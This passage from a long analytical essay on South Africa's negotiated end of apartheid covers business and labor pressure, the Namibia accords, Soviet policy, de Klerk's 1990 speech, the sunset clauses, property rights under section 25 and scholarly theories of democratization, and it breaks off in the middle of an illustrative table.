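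Part of the pressure came from labor. An executive told Ganson that once a new mineworker needed more than three weeks' training, a company could no longer fire a thousand men and replace them the next day. Anglo's mass dismissals in 1987 suggest that he overstated the change.

Anglo had long criticized the government while cooperating with it. *Anglo American Corporation and the South African state* (Hammond, 2017) examines every annual report the company issued from 1917 to 1975 and describes the relationship as "primarily symbiotic". The Truth and Reconciliation Commission reports that Anglo used the state's security forces against workers, and that twelve miners died when those forces put down a strike at its Western Deep mine. COSATU told the Commission that only mass pressure had made business change its tactics toward unions.

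The order of events supports COSATU's view. Business leaders acted after Black protesters and foreign bankers, but they were willing to be seen with the ANC more than four years before the government was. Their meetings made contact with the ANC more respectable among whites. A mining company also paid for the Mells Park talks, which the government was already using as a secret channel to the ANC.

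### Cuito Cuanavale and the Namibia accords

South Africa was also fighting a war beyond its borders. It governed Namibia, then called South West Africa, against the wishes of the United Nations, and its army fought guerrillas of the Namibian independence movement SWAPO, who had bases in Angola. In Angola, South Africa supported the rebel movement UNITA against the government, which had Cuban troops and Soviet weapons. When the Angolan army attacked UNITA in 1987, South African troops drove it back toward Cuito Cuanavale, a town in the southeast, but Angolan and Cuban forces still held the town in 1988. Cuba sent reinforcements, and some of its troops moved close to the Namibian border.

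Both sides claimed victory. Cuba and the ANC remember the battle as the defeat of apartheid's army, while South African officers said they had stopped the offensive against UNITA and had not set out to take the town. *External Influences on Southern African Transformations* (Saunders, 2019) describes the position in early 1988 as a stalemate.

In December 1988, Angola, Cuba and South Africa signed a settlement that American diplomats had mediated. Cuban troops would leave Angola, and Namibia would become independent. South Africa had already pulled its own troops out of Angola in August.

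Historians and diplomats disagree about why South Africa agreed. *Post-1989 Cold War Diplomatic Shifts in Southern Africa* (Scarnecchia, 2019) sets out two main explanations. Chester Crocker, the American official who led the mediation, emphasized the Soviet Union, which began to rethink its regional policy in 1986 and by May 1988 wanted an outcome the United States could accept. The historian Piero Gleijeses credits Black militants inside South Africa, the threat of sanctions and above all "Cuban military might". The two explanations are more compatible than Crocker and Gleijeses suggest. Cuban troops near the border made it more dangerous for South Africa to stay, and Soviet cooperation gave it reason to believe the Cubans would go home if it left.

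Pik Botha, South Africa's foreign minister, credited the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev with the breakthrough. About a month before de Klerk's speech, he also told British diplomats that the Namibian settlement had helped create the climate for negotiations at home. In that settlement, the NP had agreed to let a Black majority take over a territory it had ruled for forty years, in return for the departure of an army it feared. SWAPO had made this easier by signaling in 1988 that it would not pursue the "scientific socialism" in its 1976 program.

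### What Moscow told the ANC

The Soviet Union had long armed and trained MK, and P. W. Botha had given this as his main reason for refusing to negotiate. By the late 1980s it was a weaker excuse. Pik Botha recalled that Anatoly Adamishin, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, had told him in 1986 that Moscow was distancing itself from violence as a means of change. In April 1989 a Soviet delegation came to Pretoria for talks on Angola, the first public diplomatic mission since the two countries broke off relations 33 years earlier. By then Soviet officials were advising the ANC to seek a settlement with the white government.

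The Soviet Union seems to have changed its advice before it cut its aid. In late 1989 Vladimir Tikhomirov, a researcher at a state institute in Moscow, wrote that the Soviet Union was still one of the liberation movement's main arms suppliers, but that it would recognize any South African government elected by a majority and was not trying to set up a socialist one-party state. Vladimir Shubin, a Soviet official who had worked with the ANC, thought Gorbachev kept promising support while sacrificing the ANC for better relations with the West.

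### How the events of 1989 changed the risk

NP leaders feared losing office, but they also feared that giving Black South Africans the vote might hand the mines, banks and farms to a government that took its direction from Moscow. According to the Mail & Guardian, they knew that the South African Communist Party, the ANC's ally, planned a revolution in two phases, first national liberation under the ANC and then socialism.

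The Berlin Wall opened on November 9, 1989, and communist governments across Eastern Europe fell within weeks. An ANC government could no longer expect a superpower to finance a socialist economy or protect it from Western pressure. It would need loans from Western lenders, who would care how it treated property.

A made-up example shows why this mattered and why it could not have been enough on its own. Suppose white leaders expect continued minority rule to cost their side 40 units of wealth. They expect majority rule to cost 20 if the new government leaves most property alone and 100 if it nationalizes everything. If they think the two outcomes are equally likely, the expected cost of majority rule is 60, so they hold on to power. If the chance of nationalization falls to one in ten, the expected cost falls to 28, and they negotiate. But if minority rule were costing them only 10, they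 would hold on in both cases, so the news from Berlin could change the government's decision only if staying in power was already expensive.

De Klerk was still taking a risk, because the ANC had not yet given up nationalization. Saunders dates Mandela's change of mind on the issue to a meeting of the World Economic Forum in 1992.

### De Klerk and the speech of February 2, 1990

P. W. Botha had a stroke in January 1989 and resigned as leader of the NP soon afterwards. The party's members of Parliament chose F. W. de Klerk, whom most observers considered a conservative, to replace him. Botha stayed on as president and invited Mandela to tea in July. He resigned in August after falling out with his cabinet. De Klerk became president and led the NP to victory in the election of September 6.

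When de Klerk opened Parliament on February 2, 1990, he lifted the bans on the ANC, the Pan Africanist Congress and the Communist Party. He also removed the restrictions on 33 other organizations, including the UDF and COSATU, and promised to free Mandela unconditionally. He kept most of the state of emergency because of continuing violence in Natal, although The Conversation's *FW de Klerk made a speech 30 years ago that ended apartheid* (2020) says he ended it.

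*Address by the State President, Mr FW de Klerk* (1990) listed the advice on which the cabinet had acted. Events in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had weakened organizations that used to rely on support from there. The banned organizations were less of a threat to security than before, and the most important of them now seemed to prefer peaceful solutions. The police were confident that they could deal with violence without the bans.

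These reasons explain why de Klerk thought it was safe to lift the bans, but not why he needed to negotiate. Elsewhere in the speech he said that the alternative was growing violence, and that a new South Africa would need a growing economy and larger reserves of gold and foreign currency. He blamed the country's economic trouble on the falling gold price and overdue reforms, and never mentioned sanctions or strikes. He had good reason to leave them out, because he wanted to negotiate from strength and the Conservative Party was accusing him of surrender. His silence is therefore weak evidence that sanctions and strikes did not matter.

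The dates are more useful:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1984 | Uprising begins in the Vaal townships; intelligence officers reportedly contact the ANC |
| September 1985 | Debt standstill; Relly meets the ANC |
| Mid-1986 | Parliament repeals the pass laws; de Lange meets Mbeki |
| October 1987 | Talks funded by Gold Fields begin in England |
| May 1988 | Officials begin formal talks with Mandela |
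| December 1988 | South Africa signs the accords on Angola and Namibia |
| September 1989 | De Klerk allows a large protest march in Cape Town |
| October 1989 | De Klerk frees the remaining jailed ANC leaders except Mandela |
| November 9, 1989 | The Berlin Wall opens |
| February 2, 1990 | De Klerk lifts the bans |

Saunders finds it convincing that South Africa was already on the way to a negotiated settlement before the Berlin Wall fell, partly because of the township revolt and partly because the Cold War was winding down in Angola. Writing for E-International Relations in 2009, the political scientist Peter Vale described a meeting where he asked a leading figure from the apartheid government and a communist from the ANC about the Wall's effect. Both were dismissive, because networks of negotiation already existed at home and abroad.

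Others give the Cold War more weight. In *The Impact of the End of the Cold War on Transition*, Roni du Preez (1994) calls the thaw of the late 1980s the catalyst for the speech. Du Preez's thaw includes the changes in Soviet policy and the regional settlement, so the argument does not depend on the fall of the Berlin Wall.

The fall of the Berlin Wall was probably the biggest influence on how far and how soon de Klerk acted. In October 1989 he had freed elderly ANC prisoners but kept the organization banned. Less than three months after the Wall opened, he legalized the Communist Party along with the ANC, a decision that would have been much harder to defend to white voters while the Soviet bloc still existed.

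Mandela left prison nine days after the speech. De Klerk had included universal franchise among the aims of the coming talks, but he had also listed "no domination" and the protection of minorities. He had asked the country's Law Commission to study how a constitution could protect groups as well as individuals.

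## What the white minority was promised, 1990 to 1996

When the talks began, de Klerk's government controlled the army, the police and the treasury. After an election open to everyone, it would lose all three to a party that whites could never outvote. The ANC could promise in 1991 to leave farms and pensions alone, but it would have to keep that promise years later, when whites could no longer use the state to enforce it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A deal that would benefit both sides can fail because the side giving up power cannot trust how the other will use it.

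Suppose again that whites would lose less under majority rule than by holding on, but only if the new government left their property alone, as ANC leaders sincerely promise. If taking the property would gain the government 15 units of wealth and cost it only 5 in lost investment, whites will expect the government to break its promise and will refuse the deal. If taking it would cost the government 25 in lost investment, taxes and skills, white owners and managers have leverage of their own, and whites can believe the promise even without a written guarantee.

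The NP did not want to rely on that and sought a lasting share of power instead. South African History Online records that Gerrit Viljoen, the minister in charge of constitutional talks, saw "no possibility" of the government "simply disappearing from the political stage".

### From the white referendum to Boipatong

Formal talks opened in December 1991 at the Convention for a Democratic South Africa (CODESA). In February 1992 the Conservative Party won a by-election in a seat the National Party had held, and de Klerk responded by calling a referendum of white voters. On March 17 nearly 69 percent of them voted to continue the talks. Southern Africa Report (1992), an anti-apartheid magazine, argued that the result mainly strengthened de Klerk's position in demanding white vetoes.

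In May the talks stalled over how large a majority an elected assembly would need to adopt a new constitution. The ANC offered 70 percent for most clauses, but the government wanted 75 percent for more of them, which would have let parties with just over a quarter of the seats block the text. On May 26 the ANC withdrew its offer, and a few days later its policy conference decided on a campaign of mass action, according to South African History Online.

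On the night of June 17, men from a hostel controlled by Inkatha killed 45 people in Boipatong, one of the Vaal townships. The ANC accused the police of helping the attackers and broke off the talks. The killings made the campaign much larger and angrier, but the ANC had already decided on it.

### The general strike of August 1992

COSATU had no seat at CODESA, which South African History Online's *13 July 1992* gives as a reason for its central part in the campaign. It had already bargained with the government outside the party talks. In the Laboria Minute, which Webster and Adler describe in *Towards a Class Compromise in South Africa's "Double Transition"*, the government and employers promised to consult unions before any labor bill went to Parliament and to extend labor rights to farm workers, domestic workers and public servants. When the government introduced a value-added tax in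 late 1991 without serious consultation, COSATU led a two-day stayaway. The stayaway did not stop the tax, but the campaign against it produced a demand for a permanent forum on economic policy, and the government, unions and employers began meeting in one in 1992.

That July, COSATU and Saccola, the main employers' body, nearly agreed on a joint charter. It would have made August 3 a day devoted to ending the violence and rebuilding the economy. It also called for one person, one vote, and for an elected body, set up within six to nine months, to write the constitution. Saccola pulled out at the last moment. It told The Independent that its members did not object to those principles but feared that joint action would make them look like allies of the ANC.

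The unions went ahead with a general strike on August 3 and 4. South African History Online puts the number who stayed away at about four million. Dixon's *South Africa — Millions demand democracy* quotes the ANC leader Pallo Jordan, who estimated five million, including people in rural areas. On August 5 crowds marched in the cities and occupied government buildings.

The organizers had also prepared for dismissals, which had broken the miners' strike of 1987. The mineworkers' newspaper, reproduced by South African History Online, announced that if a company sacked strikers, the ANC and its allies would try to cut it off from its foreign markets and would call a second general strike to get the workers reinstated.

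Some in the alliance hoped to go further and spoke of a "Leipzig option", after the East German city where mass protests had helped bring down a government in 1989. They turned to Ciskei, a nominally independent homeland under a military ruler. The historian Laura Evans shows in *The Mass Action Campaign of 1992* that people there were already fighting him, and that the ANC's national leaders first tried to restrain their campaign and then to use it. On September 7 Ronnie Kasrils led marchers through a gap in a fence at Bisho, the capital, and Ciskei soldiers opened fire, killing 28. Politicsweb's *The SACP since 1990* notes that some saw Kasrils as an adventurist.

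Roelf Meyer, the government's negotiator, and Cyril Ramaphosa, the ANC's, had been meeting since August 21, less than three weeks after the strike. On September 26 de Klerk and Mandela signed the *Record of Understanding* (PA-X Peace Agreements Database, 1992). The government accepted that a single elected chamber, bound only by principles agreed beforehand, would write the constitution and serve as the interim Parliament. It promised to release the remaining political prisoners by November 15, fence hostels linked to violence, and ban the carrying of dangerous weapons in public. It acknowledged the right to peaceful mass action, and in return the ANC promised to consult its supporters about the current campaign. The two sides agreed on an interim government of national unity, but the document contains no veto for any racial group.

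This strike has as strong a claim as any to have won a political concession. Workers struck for two days to demand an elected constitution-making body, and the government agreed to one within eight weeks. They did limited harm to the economy, but they showed de Klerk that a settlement without the ANC would not hold. De Klerk was also under pressure from the violence, which he had reason to fear would get out of control after Boipatong and Bisho.

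De Klerk had not given up his main demand. In October he told a special session of Parliament that he wanted permanent power sharing, the next issue of Southern Africa Report noted. Mandatory power sharing was still at the top of his list in January 1993, according to Green Left's *South Africa's year of decision*.

Full talks resumed on April 1, 1993. Nine days later a white extremist shot dead Chris Hani, the leader of the Communist Party and one of the most popular men in the country. Workers held another national stayaway, and the talks continued. The Constitutional Court Trust's *Background to Multi party Negotiations* records that on June 1 the delegates set the election for April 27, 1994.

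### The death toll

The Truth and Reconciliation Commission put political deaths between mid-1990 and the election at about 14,000, roughly six times the toll The New York Review of Books gives for the township revolt of 1984 to 1986. Most of the dead were Black, and most died in fighting between supporters of Inkatha and the ANC, in Natal and around Johannesburg. Members of the security forces armed and trained some of the Inkatha fighters. How much senior ministers knew is still disputed, but the ANC had good reason to doubt that the police and army would obey it after an election.

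### Slovo's sunset clauses

Joe Slovo began from that doubt. He was chairman of the Communist Party and a former chief of staff of MK, and white newspapers had long treated him as the most dangerous man in the movement. In an article published in October 1992, he proposed that the ANC offer the NP a "sunset clause", under which compulsory power sharing would end after a fixed number of years. He also proposed honoring officials' contracts or compensating them for retiring, and accepting an amnesty.

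He told Carlin (1992), in *ANC radical softens his line*, that his motive was "purely selfish". Even with 70 percent of the vote, he argued, the ANC would win office without controlling the state, because the same people would still be running the ministries, courts, army and police the next morning. In his view, most of them were racists by upbringing, but their main worry was their jobs and pensions. If the ANC protected those, the far right would find fewer people willing to sabotage the new government. We the People SA's *The story of the Sunset Clause* points out that the ANC also had no civil service of its own ready to take over.

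Slovo's critics thought he was giving away what the strikers had just won. Jordan, quoted in Dixon's *Winning democracy in South Africa* (1992), said that by keeping the old police and army the ANC would be "building its own funeral pyre". He expected lenient treatment to embolden such forces. Sam Shilowa, in *Negotiations*, also argued against making concessions for the government's sake. Slovo agreed that the balance of forces favored the ANC, but answered that it might be no better in two years, while the economy was getting worse and supporters might tire of marching. The ANC adopted the outline of his plan in November.

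### The price, item by item

The negotiators wrote most of these promises into an interim constitution, which Parliament passed in December 1993. The elected assembly replaced it with a permanent one in 1996.

| Promise | How long it lasted |
|---|---|
| Cabinet seats for minority parties | Five years from 1994; the NP left after two |
| Officials' jobs | Through the transition |
| Officials' pensions | Permanent |
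| Compensation for expropriated property | Permanent, with new wording in 1996 |
| Amnesty for political crimes | Covered acts up to May 1994; cannot be undone |
| Central bank independence | Permanent |
| Acceptance of the old government's debts | Until paid; the last of the bank debt frozen in 1985 fell due in 2001 |

Any party with 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could claim a proportional share of cabinet posts. The ANC won 252 seats and the NP 82, and de Klerk became one of two deputy presidents. Under the constitution, ministers were to act in a "consensus-seeking spirit" but also to consider the need for effective government, so the NP could argue in cabinet but not block a decision. The NP left the government in mid-1996, after the assembly declined to include power sharing in the permanent constitution.

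The property clause did more to limit the new government. Under the 1993 version, the state could expropriate property only for a public purpose and had to pay compensation that a court considered just and equitable. The court would weigh the market value against other factors, such as how the owner had acquired the property. The 1996 version, section 25, kept this test but made land reform easier. It counts land reform as a public interest that can justify expropriation, and it requires courts to consider how much the state had spent helping the owner buy or improve the land. If a farm is worth R10 million today and its owner bought it with large apartheid-era subsidies, a court can award less than R10 million. Section 25 also gives people who lost land under racial laws after June 1913 a right to its return or to redress.

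The NP wanted a general amnesty but got a conditional one. Each applicant had to confess fully to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission and show that the crime had a political aim. About 7,000 people applied, many of them already in prison, and the Commission's amnesty committee refused most of them. Those who received amnesty could not be prosecuted or sued. Prosecutors brought very few cases against the many perpetrators who never applied. In 2025 President Ramaphosa appointed a commission to investigate whether officials had deliberately blocked such cases.

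An independent Reserve Bank reassured people with savings because the government could not order it to create money to pay for programs, which would have caused inflation and reduced the real value of bank deposits and bonds. Chris Stals, whom the NP had made governor in 1989, kept the post until 1999. The ANC could have tried to repudiate the old debt on the grounds that an illegitimate government had incurred it, but it wanted to borrow abroad, and the government owed most of the money to South Africans. One of the largest lenders was the officials' pension fund, so a default would also have endangered the pensions the ANC had just guaranteed.

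Labor also won a concession in the final constitution. Employers wanted it to include a right to lock workers out, as the interim constitution had. COSATU called a one-day national strike on April 30, 1996. The constitution the assembly adopted eight days later protects the right to strike and does not mention lockouts.

### Whether the old elite wrote the deal

Albertus and Menaldo's *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* opens with South Africa as an example of a democracy that outgoing rulers designed for themselves. They argue that the apartheid government was "largely in the driver's seat" during the transition, and they cite the cabinet seats, the protection of officials and a veto for whites in local government. In their view, this is why whites kept much of the economy, land reform has been slow, and income inequality was higher after two decades of ANC rule than at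 the end of apartheid. Poplak's review of the book, *Why the very DNA of most modern democracies is authoritarian in nature*, reports their finding that 66 percent of new democracies since 1800 inherited a constitution designed under dictatorship. He adds that ANC leaders also had reasons to like the arrangement, since some became rich under it.

Defenders of the settlement think the alternative was a longer war. In a speech printed by Kaieteur News (2011), an ANC leader called the sunset clause critically important in persuading the NP to end minority rule. Nobody can test this, but 14,000 people died even with a deal in sight, and the army was still intact.

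Albertus and Menaldo are convincing about property and money. The guarantees that gave the NP a share of power expired, while those that protected owners, savers and lenders are still in force. They are less convincing about who controlled the transition. The NP had asked for permanent power sharing and vetoes, and it got neither. The local veto ended with the municipal elections of 2000, and an elected assembly wrote the permanent constitution, although it had to follow principles agreed with the NP. From 2004 to 2009 the ANC led all nine provinces and had more than two-thirds of the seats in the National Assembly, so it could have rewritten section 25 without any other party's votes, but it did not try. Fear of losing investment probably explains this better than the clause itself does. Mass unemployment, which no sunset clause required, also contributed a good deal to later inequality.

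Webster and Adler object to the idea of a conservative pact between elites because it leaves out the unions. The economic forum of 1992 became a statutory council in which labor, business and government negotiate policy, and a new labor law covered every worker, including farm laborers and domestic servants. These were real gains for people who already had jobs. But the unions gained much less control over the budget, and in 1996 the government adopted a program of spending restraint that COSATU had not agreed to.

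### The Expropriation Act

By the late 2010s many ANC members blamed section 25 for the slow pace of land reform. In December 2021 a constitutional amendment to allow expropriation without compensation got 204 votes in the National Assembly, 63 short of the two-thirds it needed. The government turned to an ordinary law, which Ramaphosa, who had negotiated the settlement for the ANC, signed in January 2025. Parliament of South Africa's *Expropriation Act, 2024* (2024) replaces a law of 1975. It still requires compensation to be just and equitable, but this can mean paying nothing in some cases, such as when the owner has abandoned the land or is holding it only until the price rises.

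The Act takes effect only when the president sets a starting date, and more than a year after signing it he had not set one, according to Moonstone's *SCA's property rights ruling has lessons for new expropriation law*. Meanwhile, opponents including AfriForum, an Afrikaner lobby group, and the Democratic Alliance, which sits in Ramaphosa's coalition cabinet, challenged the Act in court. Three judges in Cape Town began five days of hearings on August 3, 2026, according to Hawker's *Unpacked* (2026). AfriForum argued that section 25 has no category of expropriation without compensation, according to Nemakonde's *Expropriation Act case* (2026). The state replied that its opponents were relying on dictionary definitions to read the section and that compensation means more than cash. On August 6 the president's lawyers suggested that the court could remove any problematic wording, according to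 eNCA's *Ramaphosa's lawyers suggest word changes from Expropriation Act* (2026). No judgment seems to have appeared by early December.

Other 2026 rulings show that courts use section 25 both to protect owners and to press the state to redistribute. In April the Supreme Court of Appeal sided with a company that wanted R16.98 million for land taken for a road in 2016, for which the roads agency had offered R190,777. The judges sent the case back to a lower court to set a just amount (BusinessTech, *Expropriation blow in a small town in South Africa*, 2026). The Constitutional Court then ruled on Tafelberg, a surplus public property near the sea in Cape Town that the province had agreed to sell in 2015 despite demands for affordable housing there. *What South Africa's Constitutional Court ruling on the Tafelberg property means*, by Gumede, Hall and Subramany, explains that the court held the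 province and the city to their duty under section 25 to give people fair access to land.

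## How scholars explain the settlement

Under the settlement, white South Africans kept their property but lost their monopoly on power. The NP did not have to accept this in 1990, because its army was intact and its police had suppressed most of the township revolt. Scholars disagree about why it settled anyway, and especially about how much it mattered that Black people did most of the country's work.

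### Elisabeth Wood's insurgent path

The political scientist Elisabeth Wood compares South Africa with El Salvador, where the army and its landowning allies fought left-wing guerrillas from 1980 until a peace agreement in 1992. She argues that both countries took an "insurgent path" to democracy, in which a long revolt by poor and working people forced the elite to negotiate. The poor played a smaller part in the transitions to democracy in Spain and Brazil.

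Wood's argument starts with a labor-repressive economy, in which owners' incomes depend on state coercion of workers as well as the market. Employers in a market economy can rely on workers' fear of unemployment, but South African mine owners and farmers also relied on the pass laws, and some Salvadoran landlords had security forces permanently stationed on their estates. Rich people in any unequal country may fear that poor voters will tax them, but owners who depend on coercion have a further reason to oppose democracy, because a government elected by the workers is unlikely to keep coercing them. Wood thinks this is why Afrikaner politicians and English-speaking businessmen, who disagreed about much else, both wanted to keep Africans from voting.

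The next step is a revolt that the army can contain but not end. Because the revolt keeps coming back, any lasting settlement has to include its leaders. P. W. Botha's government tried to bring more moderate Black leaders into constitutional talks, but those it approached refused. The ANC gained a place in the negotiations because nobody else could call off the revolt.

The costs of the revolt then change what the owners want. *Un camino insurgente a la democracia* (Wood 2001) describes how this happened in El Salvador. Guerrillas sabotaged export crops and collected "war taxes", and the government expropriated about a quarter of the country's farmland in a reform meant to win peasants away from the guerrillas. Between about 1980 and 1991, coffee output fell by 16 percent in El Salvador but rose by 14 percent in Guatemala and 50 percent in Costa Rica. By the late 1980s wealthy Salvadorans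 earned most of their income from commerce and services, where unemployment was enough to discipline workers. South Africa's rich could not escape by changing industries, because companies such as Anglo American already had interests in most of them and the revolt was reducing returns almost everywhere.

Finally, both sides could gain by going back to work together. South African mine owners and miners needed each other to earn an income, unlike rebels who live off diamonds or cocaine and can earn one without their enemies. A settlement would therefore restore income that both were losing to strikes, boycotts and sanctions. The owners could accept majority rule if the constitution protected their property, and the ANC could accept slow redistribution of wealth if its supporters got the vote.

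This last step depends most directly on Black labor. If the mines and factories could have run without Black workers, a settlement would have restored much less income, and owners would have had less reason to want one.

Wood chose two countries that differ in most respects but had both a long revolt and a negotiated democracy. The comparison shows how revolt can lead to democracy but not how often it does, because it leaves out countries where people revolted for years and got nothing.

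### What unrest did to investment

Wood's main economic evidence is that South African companies cut their investment. Private investment fell after the Durban strikes, again after Soweto, and again during the revolt of 1984 to 1987, with one short recovery around 1980 when the gold price rose. Long-term private capital left the country from 1977 onward. The falling rand also made imported machinery more expensive. Economists at the Reserve Bank, who did not usually favor political explanations, listed civil unrest and uncertainty about the country's future among the causes of the fall in investment.

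Wood rejects another possible explanation, that lower profits discouraged investment, because the trends in profits and investment do not match. In *Distribution, investment, and employment in South Africa*, Heintz (2000) tested the question more directly with figures for seven industries from 1970 to 1993. He built an index of unrest from the numbers of strikes, people detained without trial and prisoners. He estimated how much each of four changes had slowed the yearly growth of companies' buildings and equipment between 1970–75 and 1985–92.

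| Change | Estimated effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| More unrest | −4.59 |
| Lower after-tax profits | −2.29 |
| Slower growth in output | −1.81 |
| Higher cost of capital | −0.14 (not statistically significant) |

Unrest accounts for just over half of the combined effect. A typical change in profits affected investment slightly more than a typical change in unrest did, but unrest increased much more over the period. Heintz's later paper, *Capital Accumulation and Macro Policy in South Africa*, also attributes most of the decline to political instability. These figures support Wood's view that unrest mattered most, though they also indicate that profits mattered more than Wood allows.

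The estimate has two weaknesses. Two of the three parts of the index measure what the police and courts did, and the prison population probably also reflected pass-law arrests. The index therefore cannot show whether strikes, township protest or repression frightened investors most. The equation also leaves out sanctions and the debt standstill, so some of the damage Heintz attributes to unrest may have come from the foreign banks.

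Wood also interviewed business leaders in the late 1990s. An official of the Chamber of Mines told her that in the worst areas a fifth of the workforce was often kept away by barricades, and that others came in exhausted after a night of intimidation. A mining executive said the government could ban a political organization but not the workers, so people expressed their political anger at work. By then these men had some reason to present themselves as early supporters of change, but some of what they did in the 1980s supports their account. In January 1985 all the main business associations, including the Afrikaner ones, called for a common citizenship and an end to the pass laws and forced removals. That was two months after the big Transvaal stayaway and six months before Chase Manhattan stopped lending. In 1986 the Federated Chamber of Industries went further and called for a universal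 right to vote by secret ballot, with vaguely worded protection for minorities.

Wood still has to explain why the government listened to English-speaking businessmen, since the NP did not depend on their votes. Part of her answer is that the weak economy was also breaking up the NP's own coalition of white workers, Afrikaner businessmen and state employees. The party had less to offer them once growth slowed. Some of its supporters left for the Conservative Party, while Afrikaner businessmen came to see their interests as closer to those of English-speaking business.

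In a 2002 review of Wood's book, John Schiemann argues that she gives too little weight to outside influences, especially foreign lenders and the collapse of communism. She replies in effect that sanctions were themselves a response to the revolt. A 1995 study she cites found that sanctions increased as more Black workers went on strike. This answers the criticism well for sanctions, though the banks' decision also depended on years of careless short-term borrowing. It does not apply to the collapse of communism, which South African strikers did not cause.

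### Revolution, mobile capital and organized workers

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson think rulers give up power mainly because they fear revolution. In their basic model, the rich receive a share θ of national income. A revolution would destroy a share μ of that income and leave the rest to the poor, so the poor gain from revolution if:

θ > μ

If the rich receive 60 percent of all income and a revolution would destroy 40 percent of the total, the poor would raise their income from 40 percent of the original total to 60 percent by revolting. The rich could promise to share more, but they have the same commitment problem the ANC had with whites, because the poor can threaten revolution only at certain moments. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise more believable, because the poor can then set taxes themselves. The rich will use force instead if they would lose less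 by it than through those taxes.

In this model the poor only need to be dangerous to the rich, not useful to them. South Africa fits the model poorly if "revolution" means overthrowing the government, since MK was never close to doing so. Aidt and Franck, who study Britain's Great Reform Act, use a broader definition from the sociologist Charles Tilly, under which a threat exists when many people support an alternative to the government. The ANC had such support by the late 1980s. But Aidt and Franck also point out that the threat need not produce democracy if repression is enough to preserve the status quo. Botha's emergency had largely worked as repression by 1988, which leaves open why his successor thought it too expensive to continue. Wood's evidence on investment suggests one explanation, so the two theories can be combined.

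Theories of this kind have done only moderately well when researchers compare many countries. Haggard and Kaufman explain in *Inequality and Regime Change* that, in these theories, inequality gives the poor more reason to demand democracy and the rich more reason to resist it. The prediction therefore depends on other things, such as the cost of repression and how easily the rich can move their assets, and attempts to link inequality to the type of government have had mixed results.

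The political scientist Carles Boix emphasizes how easily owners can move their assets. Owners who can take their money abroad have less to fear from democracy, because an elected government has to keep taxes low to stop them from leaving. Landowners cannot move their farms, and in *Landowners and Democracy* Albertus gives this as one reason large landowners are often the group least likely to support democracy.

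Anglo American's chairman was among the first businessmen to meet the ANC, whereas Boix's theory suggests the company would have resisted majority rule to the end, because a mine is no easier to move than a farm. The theory works better for the years of negotiation, when South African companies could not move their mines but could choose where to invest next. Wood thinks the threat of capital flight reassured owners that an elected government would leave them alone.

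Dietrich Rueschemeyer, Evelyne Huber Stephens and John Stephens look at organization instead. In their 1992 book *Capitalist Development and Democracy*, which covers Europe, the Americas and the Caribbean, they argue that capitalism helps democracy by weakening landlords and creating a working class that can organize. Jacobin's *Without Workers, We Wouldn’t Have Democracy* (2019) quotes their conclusion that capitalism "creates democratic pressures in spite of capitalists, not because of them".

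This fits the history of COSATU well. Mine and factory owners, most of whom were content to leave Africans without the vote, brought together the workers who later struck against them. It also helps explain why the settlement took so long, because Black workers were indispensable as a group for decades before they had strong unions. Thirty years after the book appeared, Huber and Stephens described it in the newsletter Democracy and Autocracy as "very much a book about democracy in the industrial age".

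### Apartheid's own costs

The economist Anton Lowenberg thinks apartheid would probably have failed even without foreign sanctions. In *Why South Africa's Apartheid Economy Failed* (1997), he argues that the system became more wasteful as manufacturing replaced mining and farming. Poor schools for Africans caused a shortage of skills, controls on labor and factory locations kept people out of the jobs where they would have produced most, and defense and administration cost more every year. By his account, whites eventually lost more from the system than they gained.

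Lowenberg and Kaempfer (1998), in *The Origins and Demise of South African Apartheid*, treat apartheid as a way of transferring income to whites rather than as irrational racism. In their account, white workers and business owners pressed the state for policies that benefited them, and what each group got depended partly on how well it was organized. This implies that whites would drop a policy once it stopped benefiting them. Job reservation ended in roughly this way, after better-educated whites had left the jobs it protected.

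Apartheid's administration could be absurd. By the late 1980s, according to Wood, the system supported five presidents, 1,500 members of various parliaments and tens of thousands of local councillors.

But the theory is much better at explaining the end of labor controls than the end of white rule. Whites could have abolished the pass laws, trained African artisans, closed the homeland parliaments and still kept the vote for themselves. Botha's government was trying something close to this in 1986. Any explanation of why it failed has to include the Africans who refused to accept reform without the vote. Resistance also raised several of the costs on Lowenberg's list, including defense and capital flight.

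### Tests across many countries

The sociologist Adaner Usmani summarizes his tests of whether workers' ability to disrupt the economy leads to democracy in *Democracy and the Class Struggle* (Marxist Sociology Blog, 2019). He measured this ability by the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing, mining, construction and transport, where labor movements have historically been strongest. His data cover dozens of countries over much of the modern period. Other things equal, a country became more democratic as this share rose, and was less likely to if it had a strong landlord class. These were his two most consistent results, though he also found some evidence that education and democratic neighbors helped.

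Usmani argues that poor people get their power from their ability to interrupt the routines the rich profit from, whereas Acemoglu and Robinson attribute it to the chance of a sudden rebellion. South Africa shows that the ability to interrupt these routines is not enough by itself. About 1.5 million Africans already worked in Usmani's four industries in 1970, but they could not vote until 1994.

Another way to test the idea is to look at who took part in protests. In *Who Revolts?*, Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019) recorded which social group dominated each mass movement against a government worldwide from 1900 to 2006. Movements dominated by industrial workers led to democracy more often than other movements or no mass movement at all. This result held after they accounted for other explanations. The evidence for middle-class movements was mixed. In their summary for general readers, *We checked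 100 years of protests in 150 countries*, they add that revolts dominated by peasants rarely brought democratic reforms.

Industrial workers might simply be more likely to protest where a government is already weak. *Who Revolt?*, an earlier version of the study, included tests for this kind of problem. The result for industrial workers remained particularly strong in these tests, which can reduce the doubt but not remove it.

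Neither study measures whether employers could have replaced the workers. Dahlum and her colleagues think industrial workers succeed partly because they have unions, foreign labor networks and political parties, all of which would help them even if they were fairly easy to replace. The results are therefore good evidence that organized workers help to bring democracy, but weaker evidence that they do so because they are indispensable. Other groups matter too. *Intellectuals and Democratization, 1905-1912 and 1989-1996* (2004) found that countries with a larger share of highly educated adults made more democratic progress from 1989 to 1996, and that measures of the working class and the middle class also had significant effects.

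### An illustrative calculation

A made-up example shows how rulers' need for labor could determine whether they settle. Suppose they would earn 70 units of income a year under repression if nobody resisted, and 55 under democracy. Strikes and stayaways cut the 70 by 20 percent, to 56, and the police and army cost another 10. Repression then leaves the rulers with 46, less than they would earn under democracy, so they are better off settling.

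Now suppose machines or other workers take over part of the production. Let *a* be the share of output that no longer needs the excluded group's labor. Strikes can disrupt only the rest, so the rulers' income under repression is:

70 × [1 − 0.2 × (1 − *a*)] − 10 = 46 + 14*a*

| Share of output that no longer needs the group | Rulers' income under repression | Income under democracy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
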